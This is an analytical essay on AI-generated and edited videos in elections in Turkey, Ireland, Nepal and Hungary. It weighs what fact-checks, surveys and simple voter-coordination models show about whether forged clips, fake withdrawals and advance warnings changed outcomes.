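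On 22 May, between the two rounds of voting, Erdoğan returned to the subject on the state broadcaster TRT. Abdülkadir Selvi, a columnist close to the government, asked him who had filmed videos with whom. Erdoğan replied that Kılıçdaroğlu had videos with "those in Qandil". Duvar English's *Kılıçdaroğlu calls Erdoğan 'fabricator' over montage video linking former with PKK* (2023) quotes him as adding, "Doesn't matter if it's a montage or not", and as saying that PKK members had supported the opposition with videos. Bianet's *Erdoğan acknowledges Kılıçdaroğlu-PKK video may be fabricated* (2023) translates the montage remark as "Manipulated or not".

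İmamoğlu called this a confession, but Erdoğan conceded less than that. He never said the video was fake, and he repeated the accusation as though it did not depend on the video. The fact-checkers had shown that Karayılan was not in Kılıçdaroğlu's advertisement. They had not tried to establish whom the PKK wanted to win, and they could not have done so by tracing the footage.

Exposing the video as a forgery may achieve little because it only removes the video as evidence and returns viewers to what they believed beforehand. A viewer whose belief in the accusation rose from 50 percent to 80 percent because of the video should go back to 50, but one who was already at 80 after months of hearing the accusation at rallies should stay near 80. His belief would fall well below that only if he reasoned that a president with real evidence would not need a montage, which is unlikely if he trusts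 Erdoğan.

A later survey fits this account but can't prove it. In *Authoritarians Do It Better?*, Andı, Çarkoğlu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 1,529 people between August and October 2023, months after fact-checkers had discredited the video. About 25 percent said the video's message, that the opposition had collaborated with a terrorist organisation, was close to the truth, and 36 percent said it was far from the truth. The rest chose the middle or gave no answer. The survey did not ask who had seen the video, and nobody had asked the same people this question before the campaign.

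Andı and colleagues also combined this claim with three others about the opposition and used an algorithm to divide survey respondents into groups that differed in belief. The algorithm first separated strongly right-wing respondents, who were more likely to believe the claims, from everyone else. Nation Alliance voters stood out as more sceptical only within that second group. Many of the alliance's supporters stood closer to Erdoğan's party than to the CHP, so some of its voters may have been as receptive to the claims as his.

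Corrections also reached fewer people than the accusation. Teyit's tweet about the video reached about 338,000 users in a country with 64 million voters, although other outlets also published corrections. Television was the main source of political news. The Alliance for Securing Democracy calculates that TRT gave Erdoğan's campaign 49 hours between 1 April and 11 May, and Kılıçdaroğlu's 32 minutes. A law from the previous October made spreading false news punishable by up to three years in prison, but it had not deterred the president. Kılıçdaroğlu was one of the first people charged under it, for blaming the government for a methamphetamine epidemic.

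Kılıçdaroğlu's replies focused on whether the video was authentic, a question Erdoğan dismissed as beside the point. Kılıçdaroğlu asked how a person in the president's chair could stoop so low, told Reuters that the video was a lie, and after the TRT interview called Erdoğan a "fraudulent video fabricator". On 23 May, about 20 days after the clip began to circulate, the CHP filed a criminal complaint against Erdoğan and the people who made and spread it. By then the video was among Google's top suggestions for Kılıçdaroğlu's name.

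### Muharrem İnce leaves the race

İnce was the CHP's presidential candidate in 2018. He later left the party after internal disagreements, founded the Homeland Party and ran against both Kılıçdaroğlu and Erdoğan. His support was about 4 to 9 percent in April 2023 polls collected by Germany's civic education agency, bpb (2023). Many people urged him to withdraw to avoid splitting the opposition vote.

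He withdrew on 11 May, after a Twitter account posing as Ali Yeşildağ posted alleged sex tapes of him. The real Yeşildağ, who had accused Erdoğan of corruption, denied having any social media accounts. The impostor had first posted authentic videos of Yeşildağ, apparently to gain credibility. The researcher Tuğrulcan Elmas used the account's permanent identification number to show that it had changed its name several times. Turkish fact-checkers had caught the same account impersonating a poet in 2022. The account also promised tapes of other politicians, including some aligned with Erdoğan's party, which makes the operator's loyalties harder to guess.

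The operator is still unknown, and DFRLab describes the tape's authenticity as unverified. İnce denied making the recording and said that deepfake technology had put him in it. The tape was either a fake used to smear him or a genuine recording that he falsely denied, and his denial did not save his candidacy. Headlines about a "deepfake-influenced election" went beyond the evidence, because the rally video was an ordinary edit and nobody had established whether the tape was genuine.

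Hours after İnce withdrew, Kılıçdaroğlu blamed Russia for "montages, conspiracies, deepfake content and tapes". His posts gave no evidence, but he told Reuters the next day that he had concrete evidence. The Kremlin denied interfering. DFRLab found no obvious link between the account and Russia. In the later survey, 16 percent of respondents thought the accusation was close to the truth and 35 percent gave no answer.

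The tape's influence on İnce's decision to withdraw is also uncertain. He said his support had fallen after its publication, and a Konda poll released the day he withdrew put him at 2.2 percent. But he faced other falsehoods at the same time, including a forged receipt for a 10 million lira payment from a member of Erdoğan's party. On a single day, Teyit found four fake accounts announcing resignations from the Homeland Party. İnce also said he did not want the opposition to blame him if Kılıçdaroğlu lost.

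Whatever the poster intended, İnce's withdrawal was what many of the alliance's supporters had wanted. Reuters described it as a likely boost for Kılıçdaroğlu, and Meyer thought İnce's votes probably went to him. A smear against a minor rival may unite the opposition by removing an alternative, whereas one against a unifying leader can weaken the only person all the partners have accepted. An attacker who wanted to keep the opposition divided would have had good reason to leave İnce in the race.

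İnce's name stayed on the printed ballots and still drew 0.43 percent, so Kılıçdaroğlu gained less than two points even if he received all the rest of Konda's 2.2 percent. These transfers also could not keep Erdoğan below the 50 percent he needed to win outright, because votes moving from one opponent to another do not change his share.

### The result

In the first round, Erdoğan won 49.52 percent and Kılıçdaroğlu 44.88 percent. Sinan Oğan, a nationalist outside the alliance, took 5.17 percent and then endorsed Erdoğan. Erdoğan won the runoff on 28 May by 52.18 percent to 47.82, a margin of about 2.3 million votes.

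The April polls disagreed too much to show that the video turned the race in Erdoğan's favour. Most put Kılıçdaroğlu ahead, by between 1.5 and 9.5 points, but one by the firm ASAL, which finished on 2 April, had Erdoğan ahead by 4.6 points, almost exactly his first-round lead six weeks later. If ASAL was right, there was no reversal to explain. Even if the other polls were right, the change could have come at any time after mid-April and for many reasons. Suncem Koçer, a disinformation specialist at Koç University, said before the vote that disinformation was unlikely to sway the outcome and that the greater danger was polarisation.

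It would have been hard to isolate the video's effect even with a good poll from the week of the rally, because the HDP's real endorsement and the PKK's fictitious one would have repelled the same nationalist voters at the same time. Some may have moved to Oğan or Erdoğan because of the video, but others would have moved anyway, and no published survey covered their reasons.

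## Ireland 2025 and Nepal 2026: fake withdrawals and fake alliances

On Tuesday 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, somebody posted a fake video of Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. The Slovak clip and the Turkish rally video had each tied a candidate to something shameful. Supporters who believed the Connolly video had no reason to think less of her, but would think they could no longer vote for her.

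Several left-wing parties that normally compete with one another, including Sinn Féin, Labour and the Social Democrats, backed Connolly, an independent member of parliament, instead of running their own candidates. The presidency is largely ceremonial, so they were sharing a nominee rather than planning a government. Her main rival was Heather Humphreys of Fine Gael. Jim Gavin of Fianna Fáil had stopped campaigning on 5 October, but his name stayed on the ballot. A poll published five days before the video appeared gave Connolly 38 percent, Humphreys 20 and Gavin 5, with 18 percent undecided.

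### A counterfeit news bulletin

The video came from a Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI" and copied the evening news of RTÉ, the national broadcaster. According to RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election*, a synthetic version of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announces that Connolly has withdrawn, and a synthetic Connolly confirms it "with great regret". An imitation of the political correspondent Paul Cunningham then tells viewers that there will be no election on Friday and that Humphreys will become president automatically.

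In RTÉ's *Fresh AI concerns after quality of election deepfake*, Aidan O'Brien, who studies deepfakes at Dublin City University, called the video far better than any other he had seen in the campaign. It mixed genuine and synthetic footage and reproduced RTÉ's set and graphics, and the Irish names were spelt and pronounced correctly. O'Brien took this as a sign that the maker was probably not a foreigner. Barry Scannell, a lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, thought the motive could have been anything from a joke to foreign interference.

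Gavin's real withdrawal probably made the bulletin's claim that Connolly had withdrawn easier to believe, since voters had just seen one candidate quit. It should have made the claim that the election was cancelled harder to believe, because Gavin's exit had not stopped the election and there was no obvious reason why Connolly's would. The false cancellation was also indiscriminate, because anyone who believed it would stay at home on Friday, including Humphreys's supporters.

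Other videos from the account had less consistent aims. In one, a synthetic presenter reported early results in which 56 percent of ballots were spoilt. Another showed the chair of the National Women's Council insulting Connolly by saying she belonged in a nursing home.

### Reach and removal

Published view counts for the video differ by a factor of more than five. The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reported almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares on Facebook, while The Journal's *Connolly slams 'malicious' AI-generated deepfake claiming she dropped out of Presidential race* reported more than 160,000 views for it. The larger number probably covers the whole set of fake bulletins, because Briefly's *Catherine Connolly files complaint to Electoral Commission over viral AI deepfake videos*, which summarises the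 Irish Independent's reporting, gives it for a series that had circulated for several days. Neither figure includes views on X, where the video also spread.

Accounts differ on how quickly Meta acted. Art O'Leary, chief executive of the Electoral Commission, said in the Irish Examiner's *Disinformation, the electoral register, abuse of politicians* that a colleague spotted the video late on Tuesday, the commission reported it to Meta before midnight, and Meta had suspended the account by the time he got up at four in the morning. The Irish Times reported that the video was up for almost twelve hours and that Meta removed the account on Wednesday after the Irish Independent contacted the company.

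Both accounts could be right if the video went up on Tuesday afternoon, but then O'Leary's later statement to a parliamentary committee that his staff had caught it "within minutes" of its appearing, reported in RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*, would be untrue. Culloty (2025) writes in *EDMO Ireland comments on AI-generated election disinformation* that the video appeared late on Tuesday night, after the last television debate. Twelve hours from then would be well into Wednesday morning, after the suspension that O'Leary describes. None of these accounts gives an upload time, which would resolve the conflict.

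The commission could only ask for the video's removal. *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published under the commission's Irish name, Coimisiún Toghcháin, explains that its formal powers over online disinformation had not yet come into force. The commission had priority access to the platforms' reporting channels. YouTube, which had labelled the video as synthetic, closed the account's channel on Wednesday. X left copies up and said it would label them as manipulated.

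Meta was less responsive to other people who reported fakes. O'Brien and Culloty (2026), in *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?*, recorded how platforms responded to posts that their research group flagged during the campaign through an EU scheme. The platforms acted on half of the 26 AI-generated items, and only YouTube and TikTok acted on any. Facebook removed the Connolly video within hours but did nothing about the AI-generated items this group sent it. A coalition whose leader is impersonated would be unwise to count on the faster response, particularly where the electoral authority is hostile or has no such access.

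Connolly won in a landslide, and officials announced the result on 25 October. The video may still have affected her margin, since nobody knows what it would otherwise have been, but the effect can't have been large. Voters spoilt 213,738 ballots, which ISD's *Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025), a review by a research group that tracks disinformation, puts at close to 13 percent of the total. That implies about 1.65 million ballots. If all 30,000 Facebook views had come from different Connolly supporters who then stayed at home, she would have lost votes equal to less than 2 percent of that total, compared with her 18-point lead in the poll.

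### Leaving a leader one still admires

A fake withdrawal can also affect supporters who know it is fake, because they want to back whomever the others back, as in Dewan and Myatt's model.

Suppose a coalition has a joint candidate, but each supporter's own party also has a weaker candidate on the ballot. One supporter prefers the joint candidate but will vote for him only if she expects at least 60 percent of the other supporters to do so. Below that level, she thinks he will lose, and she would rather help her own party. Before the fake appears, she expects 80 percent of the others to vote for him.

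Then a video shows the candidate withdrawing. She has just watched him speak live, so she knows it is false. But she has to guess what share of the others, b, will believe it and give up on him. The backing she now expects is

80% × (1 − b)

If she thinks one in ten will be fooled, she expects 72 percent and stays, but if she thinks three in ten will be fooled, she expects 56 percent and leaves. The tipping point is one in four, and her opinion of the candidate is the same throughout.

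If all the supporters use the same threshold and guess that the video will fool three in ten of them, the candidate loses them all, including those who never believed it. This happens even if the video really fooled only one in twenty.

A candidate with a comfortable reserve of expected support is much harder to dislodge:

| Backing expected before the fake | Share of the others who must seem fooled before she leaves |
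|---|---|
| 65% | 8% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 95% | 37% |

The attack therefore works best against a new or shaky alliance, whose supporters were not sure of one another to begin with.

Real supporters have different thresholds, and some ignore the odds altogether. About 100,000 people voted for Gavin almost three weeks after he really had stopped campaigning. Some may have missed the news and others may have been protesting, but clearly not all of them were calculating whether he could win. A candidate with many such loyal voters would lose only part of his support to a fake withdrawal.

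This chain of reasoning also fits the Irish election poorly. Irish voters rank the candidates, so a Connolly supporter could put her first and still help someone else if she was eliminated. There was also no second left-wing candidate to switch to. The video's victims were more likely to be people who simply believed it. The 60 percent example fits elections where each voter chooses one candidate and the one with the most votes wins. It also fits decisions that coalition members make before polling day, such as where to send money and canvassers, because a party can't rank those.

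### Three men walking in Nepal

Nepal fills most seats in its lower house by first-past-the-post, so voters there have more reason than Irish voters to worry about how others will vote. Before the election of 5 March 2026, an AI-generated video showed the well-known politicians Balendra Shah, Kulman Ghising and Rabi Lamichhane walking together. Shah was a rapper who had become mayor of Kathmandu in 2022, Ghising had run the state electricity authority, and Lamichhane, a former television presenter, led the Rastriya Swatantra Party. Many viewers took the video to mean that the three had formed an alliance.

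Viewers of such a video can infer an alliance without anyone in it announcing one, which leaves a fact-checker with little to correct except the claim that the walk took place. The video can also be fake even when some of the politicians do have a deal. Politicians who appeal to the same voters often negotiate, and at any given moment two of the three might have an understanding that the third has refused or abandoned. The label "AI-generated" would then be accurate, but voters would not learn from it which of the three were allies.

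A false alliance can attract supporters as well as drive them away. The voter in the example would not support a candidate if she expected only 50 percent of the others to do so. If a video of him with two popular partners raised her estimate to 65 percent, she would support him, then leave when the partners denied the story. Another voter might abandon Shah at once because she dislikes Lamichhane. A denial can also do damage, since a leader who firmly rules out an alliance may offend someone he hopes to ally with next month. None of this establishes that the Nepali video changed votes on 5 March, because the reaction to it is evidence only of how people interpreted it.

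A fake audio clip from the same campaign paired Swarnim Wagle, an economist in Lamichhane's party, with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Many Nepalis resent Indian influence over their politics, so an apparent link to Modi could hurt Wagle's reputation and make him an awkward partner. The clip is more like the forged Slovak phone call than the video of the three men, because Wagle could deny the exchange but could not prove that he and Modi had never spoken privately.

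### What a leader can refute by turning up

Connolly could settle whether she was still running by saying so, because the decision was hers. "I am absolutely still a candidate for President of Ireland," she said on Wednesday. Unlike Šimečka's bare denial, her statement was hard to doubt, because a candidate who had really withdrawn would have no reason to make it and then keep campaigning.

RTÉ reported that the video was circulating while Connolly took part in the final television debate, which would have shown viewers that she was still running. Culloty's later timing would put it after the debate. The difference matters a little because the fake newsreader says that she withdrew "in the last few minutes", so a viewer who had watched her debate an hour earlier could still have believed that she had quit afterwards.

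The silence of other news outlets was further evidence against the video. Scannell found it so realistic that he checked RTÉ's website and other news sites for the story. None had it, and when he went back to the Facebook page he saw that it was an AI account. His check works because every news site would report the leading candidate's withdrawal almost immediately. If there is only a 1 percent chance that all of them would miss it for an hour, a viewer who was 90 percent sure that Connolly had quit should be only about 8 percent sure after an hour without any reports. Finding nothing would be much weaker evidence against a secret recording, since other newsrooms may not have the file or may still be trying to verify it.

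The forger imitated RTÉ so that viewers wouldn't feel the need to check other sources. The Journal's *Meta, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn didn't act on 77% of misinformation reported* (2026) attributes the quick debunking partly to cruder AI videos that the same uploader had posted earlier. The account also had "AI" in its name. The forger could have removed both clues by opening a new account without "AI" in the name.

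A fake alliance takes more people to refute than a fake withdrawal. Any supposed partner can disprove a formal agreement by publicly rejecting it, because it needs everyone's consent. But if Shah alone had appeared on a stage, he would have shown only that he was still campaigning. Voters who suspected a quiet deal would also have wanted to hear from the other two, preferably at the same time and through a channel they already trusted for such announcements.

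A refutation also has to be public to repair expectations. The supporter in the 60 percent example already knew that the video was false, so telling her privately would change nothing. She needs to know that the others know. Removing the video stops it from reaching new people but does not inform those who have already seen it. A clear, prominent report on the evening news informs them and lets them know that others have been informed too. RTÉ could name the candidate and describe the fake in detail, which the Slovak police did not do in their warning. But a report that dwells on how many people saw the video and how convincing they found it may raise each supporter's guess about how many others were fooled.

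### The deadline

Connolly issued her denial more than a day before the polls opened at seven on Friday morning, so the broadcaster, the press and the commission all had time to repeat it. That lead time depended on the day the forger chose. If the video had been posted at noon on Friday and Facebook had again taken twelve hours to remove it, it would have stayed up until midnight, two hours after the polls closed. Connolly could have appeared on television within the hour, but supporters who had decided not to vote might not have been watching.

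Coalition partners may have to decide much sooner than voters. A party leader who hears in the evening that the joint candidate has quit, and believes it, may release his members within hours to support someone else. Even if he learns the truth by morning, his partners have seen how quickly he left, and some of his members may already have promised to help a rival.

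## Hungary 2026: AI videos against an opposition leader who won

Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won Hungary's parliamentary election on 12 April 2026, ending sixteen years of government by Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz. During the campaign, Fidesz, friendly media outlets and several nominally separate groups published large numbers of AI-generated videos. Krekó, Demény and colleagues judged in *Hungary's 2026 Election* that no other EU country had yet experienced AI disinformation to that degree. Magyar twice warned voters about damaging videos before anyone had seen them. The first warning was about a recording that might have been genuine.

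### One party in place of an alliance

Magyar came from Fidesz circles. According to Direkt36's *Inside the rise of Viktor Orbán’s unexpected challenger*, one of his closest friends was a minister in Orbán's government, and an exclusive government club shut Magyar out only in the autumn of 2023. Global Voices' *Heavy use of AI increases tensions in Hungary’s upcoming election* (2026) recounts that he criticised Fidesz in a February 2024 interview on the YouTube channel Partizán and launched Tisza the next month.

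That spring he also published a secret recording of his former wife, Judit Varga, who had been Orbán's justice minister. In it she describes how people close to another minister tampered with the files of a corruption case. According to iDNES.cz's *Nadávky, ponižování i zinscenovaná sebevražda. Péter Maygar čelí obviněním své exmanželky*, the recording started his rapid rise and mass protests against the government. Varga has since accused him of blackmailing her with it, and he rejects her accusations.

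Tisza won 30 percent of the vote in the European election of June 2024. Political Capital, a Hungarian research institute that studied the campaign, argues that Fidesz had long benefited from a belief, even among voters who disliked the party, that nobody else could win. By June 2025 that belief had gone. A Medián poll found that people thought Magyar would be a more competent prime minister than Orbán, by 53 percent to 44, and that slightly more expected Tisza to win than expected Fidesz to.

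These expectations largely replaced the negotiations that unite parties in a formal coalition. Most Hungarian members of parliament represent single-member districts, where a divided opposition helps the government, so a voter who preferred a smaller party had good reason to back Tisza once she expected others to. Six opposition parties had run together against Orbán in 2022 and lost. Tisza took most of the older parties' voters instead of making a deal with their leaders.

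A smear against Magyar therefore had fewer audiences to influence than one against Kılıçdaroğlu. No allied party leader could hear a recording, decide that Magyar had betrayed him and leave with a block of votes. Voters who lost faith in Magyar would have had to leave individually, and most districts had no other strong opposition candidate. Tisza, however, began as what Political Capital calls a "one-man show". It gave other politicians more prominence as the campaign went on, but none matched his standing, so a recording that ruined Magyar would probably have ruined Tisza too.

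Someone used Facebook advertisements in one district to try to draw voters back to the smaller parties. The ads promoted minor opposition candidates and disparaged the Tisza candidate, according to EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary*, a pre-election brief based on the work of the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz. The minor parties denied placing the ads and said they suspected Fidesz.

### Forged speech and open fiction

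On 28 October 2025 Balázs Orbán, the prime minister's chief political aide (and no relation), posted a 38-second video on Facebook in which Magyar seems to say that the pension system is too generous and that some pensions should be taxed. The video had no label, and EU rules requiring one had not yet taken effect. The next day Magyar announced a criminal complaint for defamation. Komuves (2025) reported in *Hungary’s opposition leader to file criminal complaint over alleged deepfake video* that the aide did not answer questions about the video but accused Magyar of trying to silence people who revealed Tisza's real intentions. The aide took the same line as Erdoğan had with "montage or not".

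Gábor Polyák, a media scholar at Eötvös Loránd University, told Reuters that Hungarian law protects against defamatory fake videos but that the courts had not yet tested this protection. EDMO's brief, written about five months later, confirms that Magyar never said the words and mentions no outcome for the complaint.

Most of the campaign's AI videos were not presented as real recordings. In one, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, telephones Magyar and orders him in Hungarian to send money to Ukraine. A group called the National Resistance Movement made the video, which appeared on Viktor Orbán's own Facebook page. One of the group's founders stood for parliament on the Fidesz list. The group's videos received millions of views. Lakmusz decided not to fact-check such material because viewers could easily recognise it as AI, though it noted experts' warnings that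 a scene can strongly affect people's emotions even when they know it is invented.

Openly fictional attacks leave their target little to deny. Magyar could say that he never proposed to tax pensions, and a reporter could look for the original speech. But denying that he took a phone call in von der Leyen's cartoonish office would have made him look foolish and repeated the charge that he takes orders from Brussels. That charge was about what he would do once in power, so nobody could disprove it before the election.

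The line between fiction and deception is debatable. The most notorious video of the campaign shows a girl waiting for her father, a soldier, while his captors execute him. It got 714,000 views on one Fidesz page and 842,000 on another. Political Capital calls the video fully realistic, while Lakmusz lists it among the material that was easy to recognise. Both could be right, since the video can look like real war footage even if most Hungarians know their army is not at war.

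Some videos also put false quotations in fictional scenes. Fidesz's youth wing had trimmed a sentence by the Tisza politician Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi so that he seemed to call for the return of conscription, when he had said that Hungary's situation did not require it. An AI video then showed him and Magyar breaking into a young couple's home to drag the man into the army, and included the doctored clip. Viewers who recognized that the break-in was invented might still have believed the quotation because it was in Ruszin-Szendi's own voice.

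Pro-government media also circulated an AI-written "Tisza programme" that included an extra tax on pets. Krekó and colleagues report that every household received a tabloid newspaper about these supposed promises despite a court ruling.

*Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary’s Orbán* (Lee and Roache, 2026) describes 34 anonymous TikTok accounts whose AI videos attacking Magyar had drawn about 10 million views. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sources, found the accounts but could not establish who ran them. TikTok confirmed that they belonged to a covert influence operation and banned them.

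One of the accounts posted six fake news reports in which an AI-generated anchor discussed Magyar's supposed anger problem. In one, a behavioural scientist who appears not to exist diagnosed him with suppressed aggression. The footage of Magyar was genuine and showed him mildly annoyed at press events. Detection software identified the anchor as synthetic in every report, but it could not show that the diagnosis was baseless. The six reports had 385,000 views by 16 March, less than 4 percent of the network's total. Most of the accounts' other material was harder to mistake for news, including talking animals and an imitation Johnny Depp who complains about electricity prices in a restaurant.

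### Magyar's own clip of Orbán

Government supporters accused Magyar of doing the same. In April 2025 he posted a clip in which Orbán says that Hungary supports Ukraine's membership of the European Union, and asked whether the prime minister ever told the truth. Hungarian Conservative's *Opposition Leader Magyar Caught Using Manipulated Video to Smear Orbán over Ukraine* called the clip manipulated. The outlet is friendly to Orbán's government, but it printed the longer statement, so readers can check the charge.

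Orbán did say it, at a 2016 press conference with Ukraine's prime minister. The clip left out his remarks that membership was not then on the agenda and that several steps had to come first, which made a distant prospect look closer to current policy. The footage was also nine years old and predated the full-scale invasion. But even the full statement begins with Orbán making it "absolutely clear" that Hungary supports Ukrainian membership. The clip was a mild cheapfake that misled viewers about timing and conditions but used no AI. It was still embarrassing for Magyar. Two days earlier, after a pro-government influencer shared a doctored photograph of him with a Ukrainian flag, he had promised to make such falsifications a crime.

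This was not typical of Tisza's campaign. Lakmusz found that the party mostly used more ordinary distortions, such as misleading price statistics. Lakmusz also did not find comparable amounts of AI content from opposition parties.

### What the survey measured

Between 23 and 26 March 2026, Political Capital interviewed a representative sample of 1,000 adults by telephone about AI content in the campaign. Seventy-three percent said they had seen such content on social media. Of those who had seen deepfake videos, 52 percent had been unsure whether a video was authentic, and 37 percent said manipulated content had fooled them at some point. Ninety percent of respondents considered such tools entirely unacceptable in politics, and 3 percent considered them somewhat acceptable.

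Krekó and colleagues, who worked on the survey, give the 73 percent as a share of respondents, while Political Capital's later study gives it as a share of social media users. About 27 percent of adults had encountered AI content and knew it had misled them if the 73 percent is a share of all adults, and fewer if it is a share of social media users.

The answers cannot show how many people the videos deceived. Only people who later learned the truth could report having been fooled, so the 37 percent omits anyone who still believed a fake. Respondents also tended to overrate their ability to spot fakes. Reported exposure was higher among Tisza supporters, at 88 percent, perhaps partly because people are quicker to call a video manipulative when it attacks their own side.

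The 52 percent also matters for genuine recordings, because a leader caught on tape could exploit the uncertainty. Neither published account of the survey includes the number of people who had dismissed an authentic recording as AI, which would measure the liar's dividend more directly.

### Explaining the defeat afterwards

Tisza won 55.8 percent of the domestic party-list vote and 141 of the 199 seats, more than the 133 needed to amend the constitution. Fidesz and its allied Christian Democrats won 36.3 percent and 52 seats. The radical-right party Mi Hazánk won the remaining six.

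Krekó and colleagues attributed the videos' failure to the public's dislike of AI manipulation, fatigue with government disinformation, voters' greater trust in Magyar than in Orbán, and Magyar's attention to health care, education and corruption. Political Capital added that fear of war had reached saturation, and that Fidesz lost its advantage in paid advertising when Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU in autumn 2025. Fidesz and its affiliates had accounted for 87 percent of Hungarian spending on such advertisements in the first nine months of that year. Mérték, a media research group, argued in *Mertek Fuzetek 46* (2026) that Fidesz still dominated public channels but believed its own propaganda and polls more than voters did.

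These judgements came after the result was known, and the first two are from the same group of researchers. If Fidesz had won, someone could have cited the 37 percent who were fooled as a reason. The 90 percent disapproval does not explain much either, since people can object to a technique and still be frightened by it.

Some evidence from before the vote supports the claim that the videos gained Fidesz little. The independent pollster IDEA had Tisza ahead by 48 percent to 38 among certain voters in mid-February, and Politico's figures for 19 March were 48 to 39, so the gap hardly changed over five weeks of heavy campaigning. A pollster close to the government had Fidesz six points ahead in February, but the result makes that hard to believe. The share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026, although that threat was the main subject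 of the AI videos. But Tisza already led before most of the videos appeared, and the videos may have made Fidesz's defeat smaller by keeping some wavering voters loyal.

### A warning about a tape

On 10 February 2026 journalists received a link to radnaimark.hu, a website named after Tisza's vice-president, Márk Radnai. It showed a black-and-white picture of an empty bed, apparently taken by a camera near the ceiling, with the words "coming soon". Radnai said that somebody else had registered the address and that he did not know the room.

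Magyar responded the same day with a post saying he suspected Fidesz would release a video of him and his then-girlfriend having sex, "recorded with secret service equipment and possibly faked" (translated in Insight Hungary's *Peter Magyar takes legal action against "Russian style" smear campaign*, 2026). He ended the post by inviting his opponents to forge whatever they liked (reproduced in 444's *Magyar Péter*, 2026). Fidesz denied any involvement.

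Two days later, Magyar said in a video message that in August 2024 his former girlfriend, Evelin Vogel, had taken him to a flat where there was alcohol and what looked like drugs on the table. He said that he touched none of it and that he and Vogel had consensual sex. He also demanded that anyone who released footage release all of it, uncut. Vogel told the news site 444 that she had not placed a camera there and was also a victim of the threat, according to TVN24's *Groźby ujawnienia sekstaśmy. Peter Magyar składa zawiadomienie*. Magyar filed a complaint against unknown offenders over the suspected secret recording, but the police rejected it in early April.

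Reporters had meanwhile found a rental flat in central Budapest that matched the picture. 444 could not tell whether the image came from a hidden camera or was generated with AI from pictures of the flat (*Van egy lakáshotel a Nagykörúton, ami pontosan úgy néz ki*, 2026).

Neither guess was right, if the site's later investigation is accurate. Bábel (2026), in *Radnaimark.hu*, reconstructed the affair from police testimony, documents and interviews. The fullest summary is Origo's *Kubatovékra akarják ráhúzni a radnaimark.hu körüli botrányt* (2026), although Origo is friendly to Fidesz. It says somebody rented the flat on 15 December 2025, rumpled the bed and photographed it with a phone. The picture was therefore a real photograph of the right room, but taken sixteen months after the night in question.

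The news site 444 linked the photograph to an aide of Gábor Kubatov, Fidesz's party director. The aide denied discussing the website with the businessman who allegedly alerted Fidesz to the story, and RTL's *Kubatov Gábor embere készíthette a Magyar Péter elleni lejáratófotót a 444 szerint* (2026) reports that Fidesz denied Kubatov's involvement. Portfolio's *Kiderülhetett, hogyan tervezték meg a Magyar Péter elleni egyik legnagyobb, de bebukott* (2026) notes that it remains unproven who ordered and paid for the campaign.

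No intimate video appeared. Several people offered to sell one, but none could produce it, and the host of the party denied that the flat had a hidden camera. 444 found no trace of a recording but could not rule one out. Late in the campaign, someone published a clip of a video call in which the host talked about the night. According to 444, a restaurant worker had secretly recorded the call, and only an edited part came out. The host said the editing had distorted his words. The website disappeared the day after the election.

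Political Capital, citing experiments on prebunking, credits Magyar's warnings with weakening the smear and suggests that they may have discouraged some pro-government outlets from using the story fully. In February, 444's *Kettős életű, hazug, és volt a buliban drog is* (2026) had similarly argued that his unexpected frankness probably interrupted a carefully paced series of hints. The later investigation suggests that the organisers had no video, so deterrence is less likely to be the main reason why none appeared. His frankness could still have helped by answering the question that the hints were meant to keep people asking.

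### Fourteen clips

On 10 March, Magyar warned for the second time, saying that Fidesz and Russian services would launch a smear campaign within days, mainly on TikTok. European Pravda's *Magyar reveals details of Orbán's disinformation campaign* (2026) reports his claim that they had prepared 14 AI-generated clips about "the Tisza candidate" and the candidate's family, and would pay the owners of fake accounts to spread them. The wording suggests a local candidate, not Magyar himself. The Kremlin and Orbán's government denied Russian interference.

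NewsGuard's findings about TikTok, published ten days later, do not confirm the warning's details. Of the 34 accounts, 22 date from two days in January, and the videos that Lee and Roache describe attack Magyar and his policies, not a candidate's relatives. Lakmusz analysed three articles on newly created websites that researchers had linked to a Russian group, including one that connected a Tisza politician with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The warning was right about the general kind of attack, but neither investigation describes 14 clips that fit it.

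When a predicted smear does not appear, the warning may have deterred the attacker, or the leader may have been misinformed or have invented the threat. Magyar's supporters could call his warning a success if the clips never appeared and say he had been right if they did.

### Prebunking or a denial in advance

A leader's warning about a coming recording is prebunking if the recording is false, and an attempt to collect the liar's dividend before anyone has seen the evidence if it is genuine. In both cases, the warning raises listeners' estimate of f, the chance of a fake if he is innocent.

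The first two rows of the table below repeat the earlier figures for a trusting ally whose estimate of f rises from 0.002 to 0.05. But she may also wonder why the leader warned of a forgery in advance. A guilty leader knows what he did and where a camera might have been, while an innocent one learns of a forgery only if the plan leaks. The last row assumes she thinks a guilty leader is five times as likely as an innocent one to give such a warning.

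| What the ally hears first | Belief in guilt before the recording appears | Belief after it appears |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10% | 92% |
| A warning that she takes at face value | 10% | 31% |
| A warning that makes her suspicious | 36% | 69% |

Even a suspicious ally finds the recording less convincing if she was warned about it. A guilty leader who is sure the recording will come out therefore gains by warning her first. If it never comes out, the warning has only made her suspicious. The same figures apply to an innocent leader, so a decision to warn is weak evidence of innocence.

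The content of the warning can be better evidence. Magyar's phrase on 10 February, "possibly faked", could have let him deny almost anything a video might show. On 12 February he confirmed the sex, the flat and the date, and mentioned the substances on the table, although the host told police that no drugs were visible. After that he could hardly have called a genuine video of the encounter a fake. He could still have used the warning to dismiss any footage of him taking drugs, which he denied doing. None of the witnesses who spoke to 444 claimed to have seen him take any.

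His demand for the uncut footage also gave observers a way to check his account, since a complete recording could have contradicted it. The demand carried little risk if he believed nobody had such footage. It would have been more convincing if he had agreed beforehand on an independent expert to examine the original file and promised to accept the finding.

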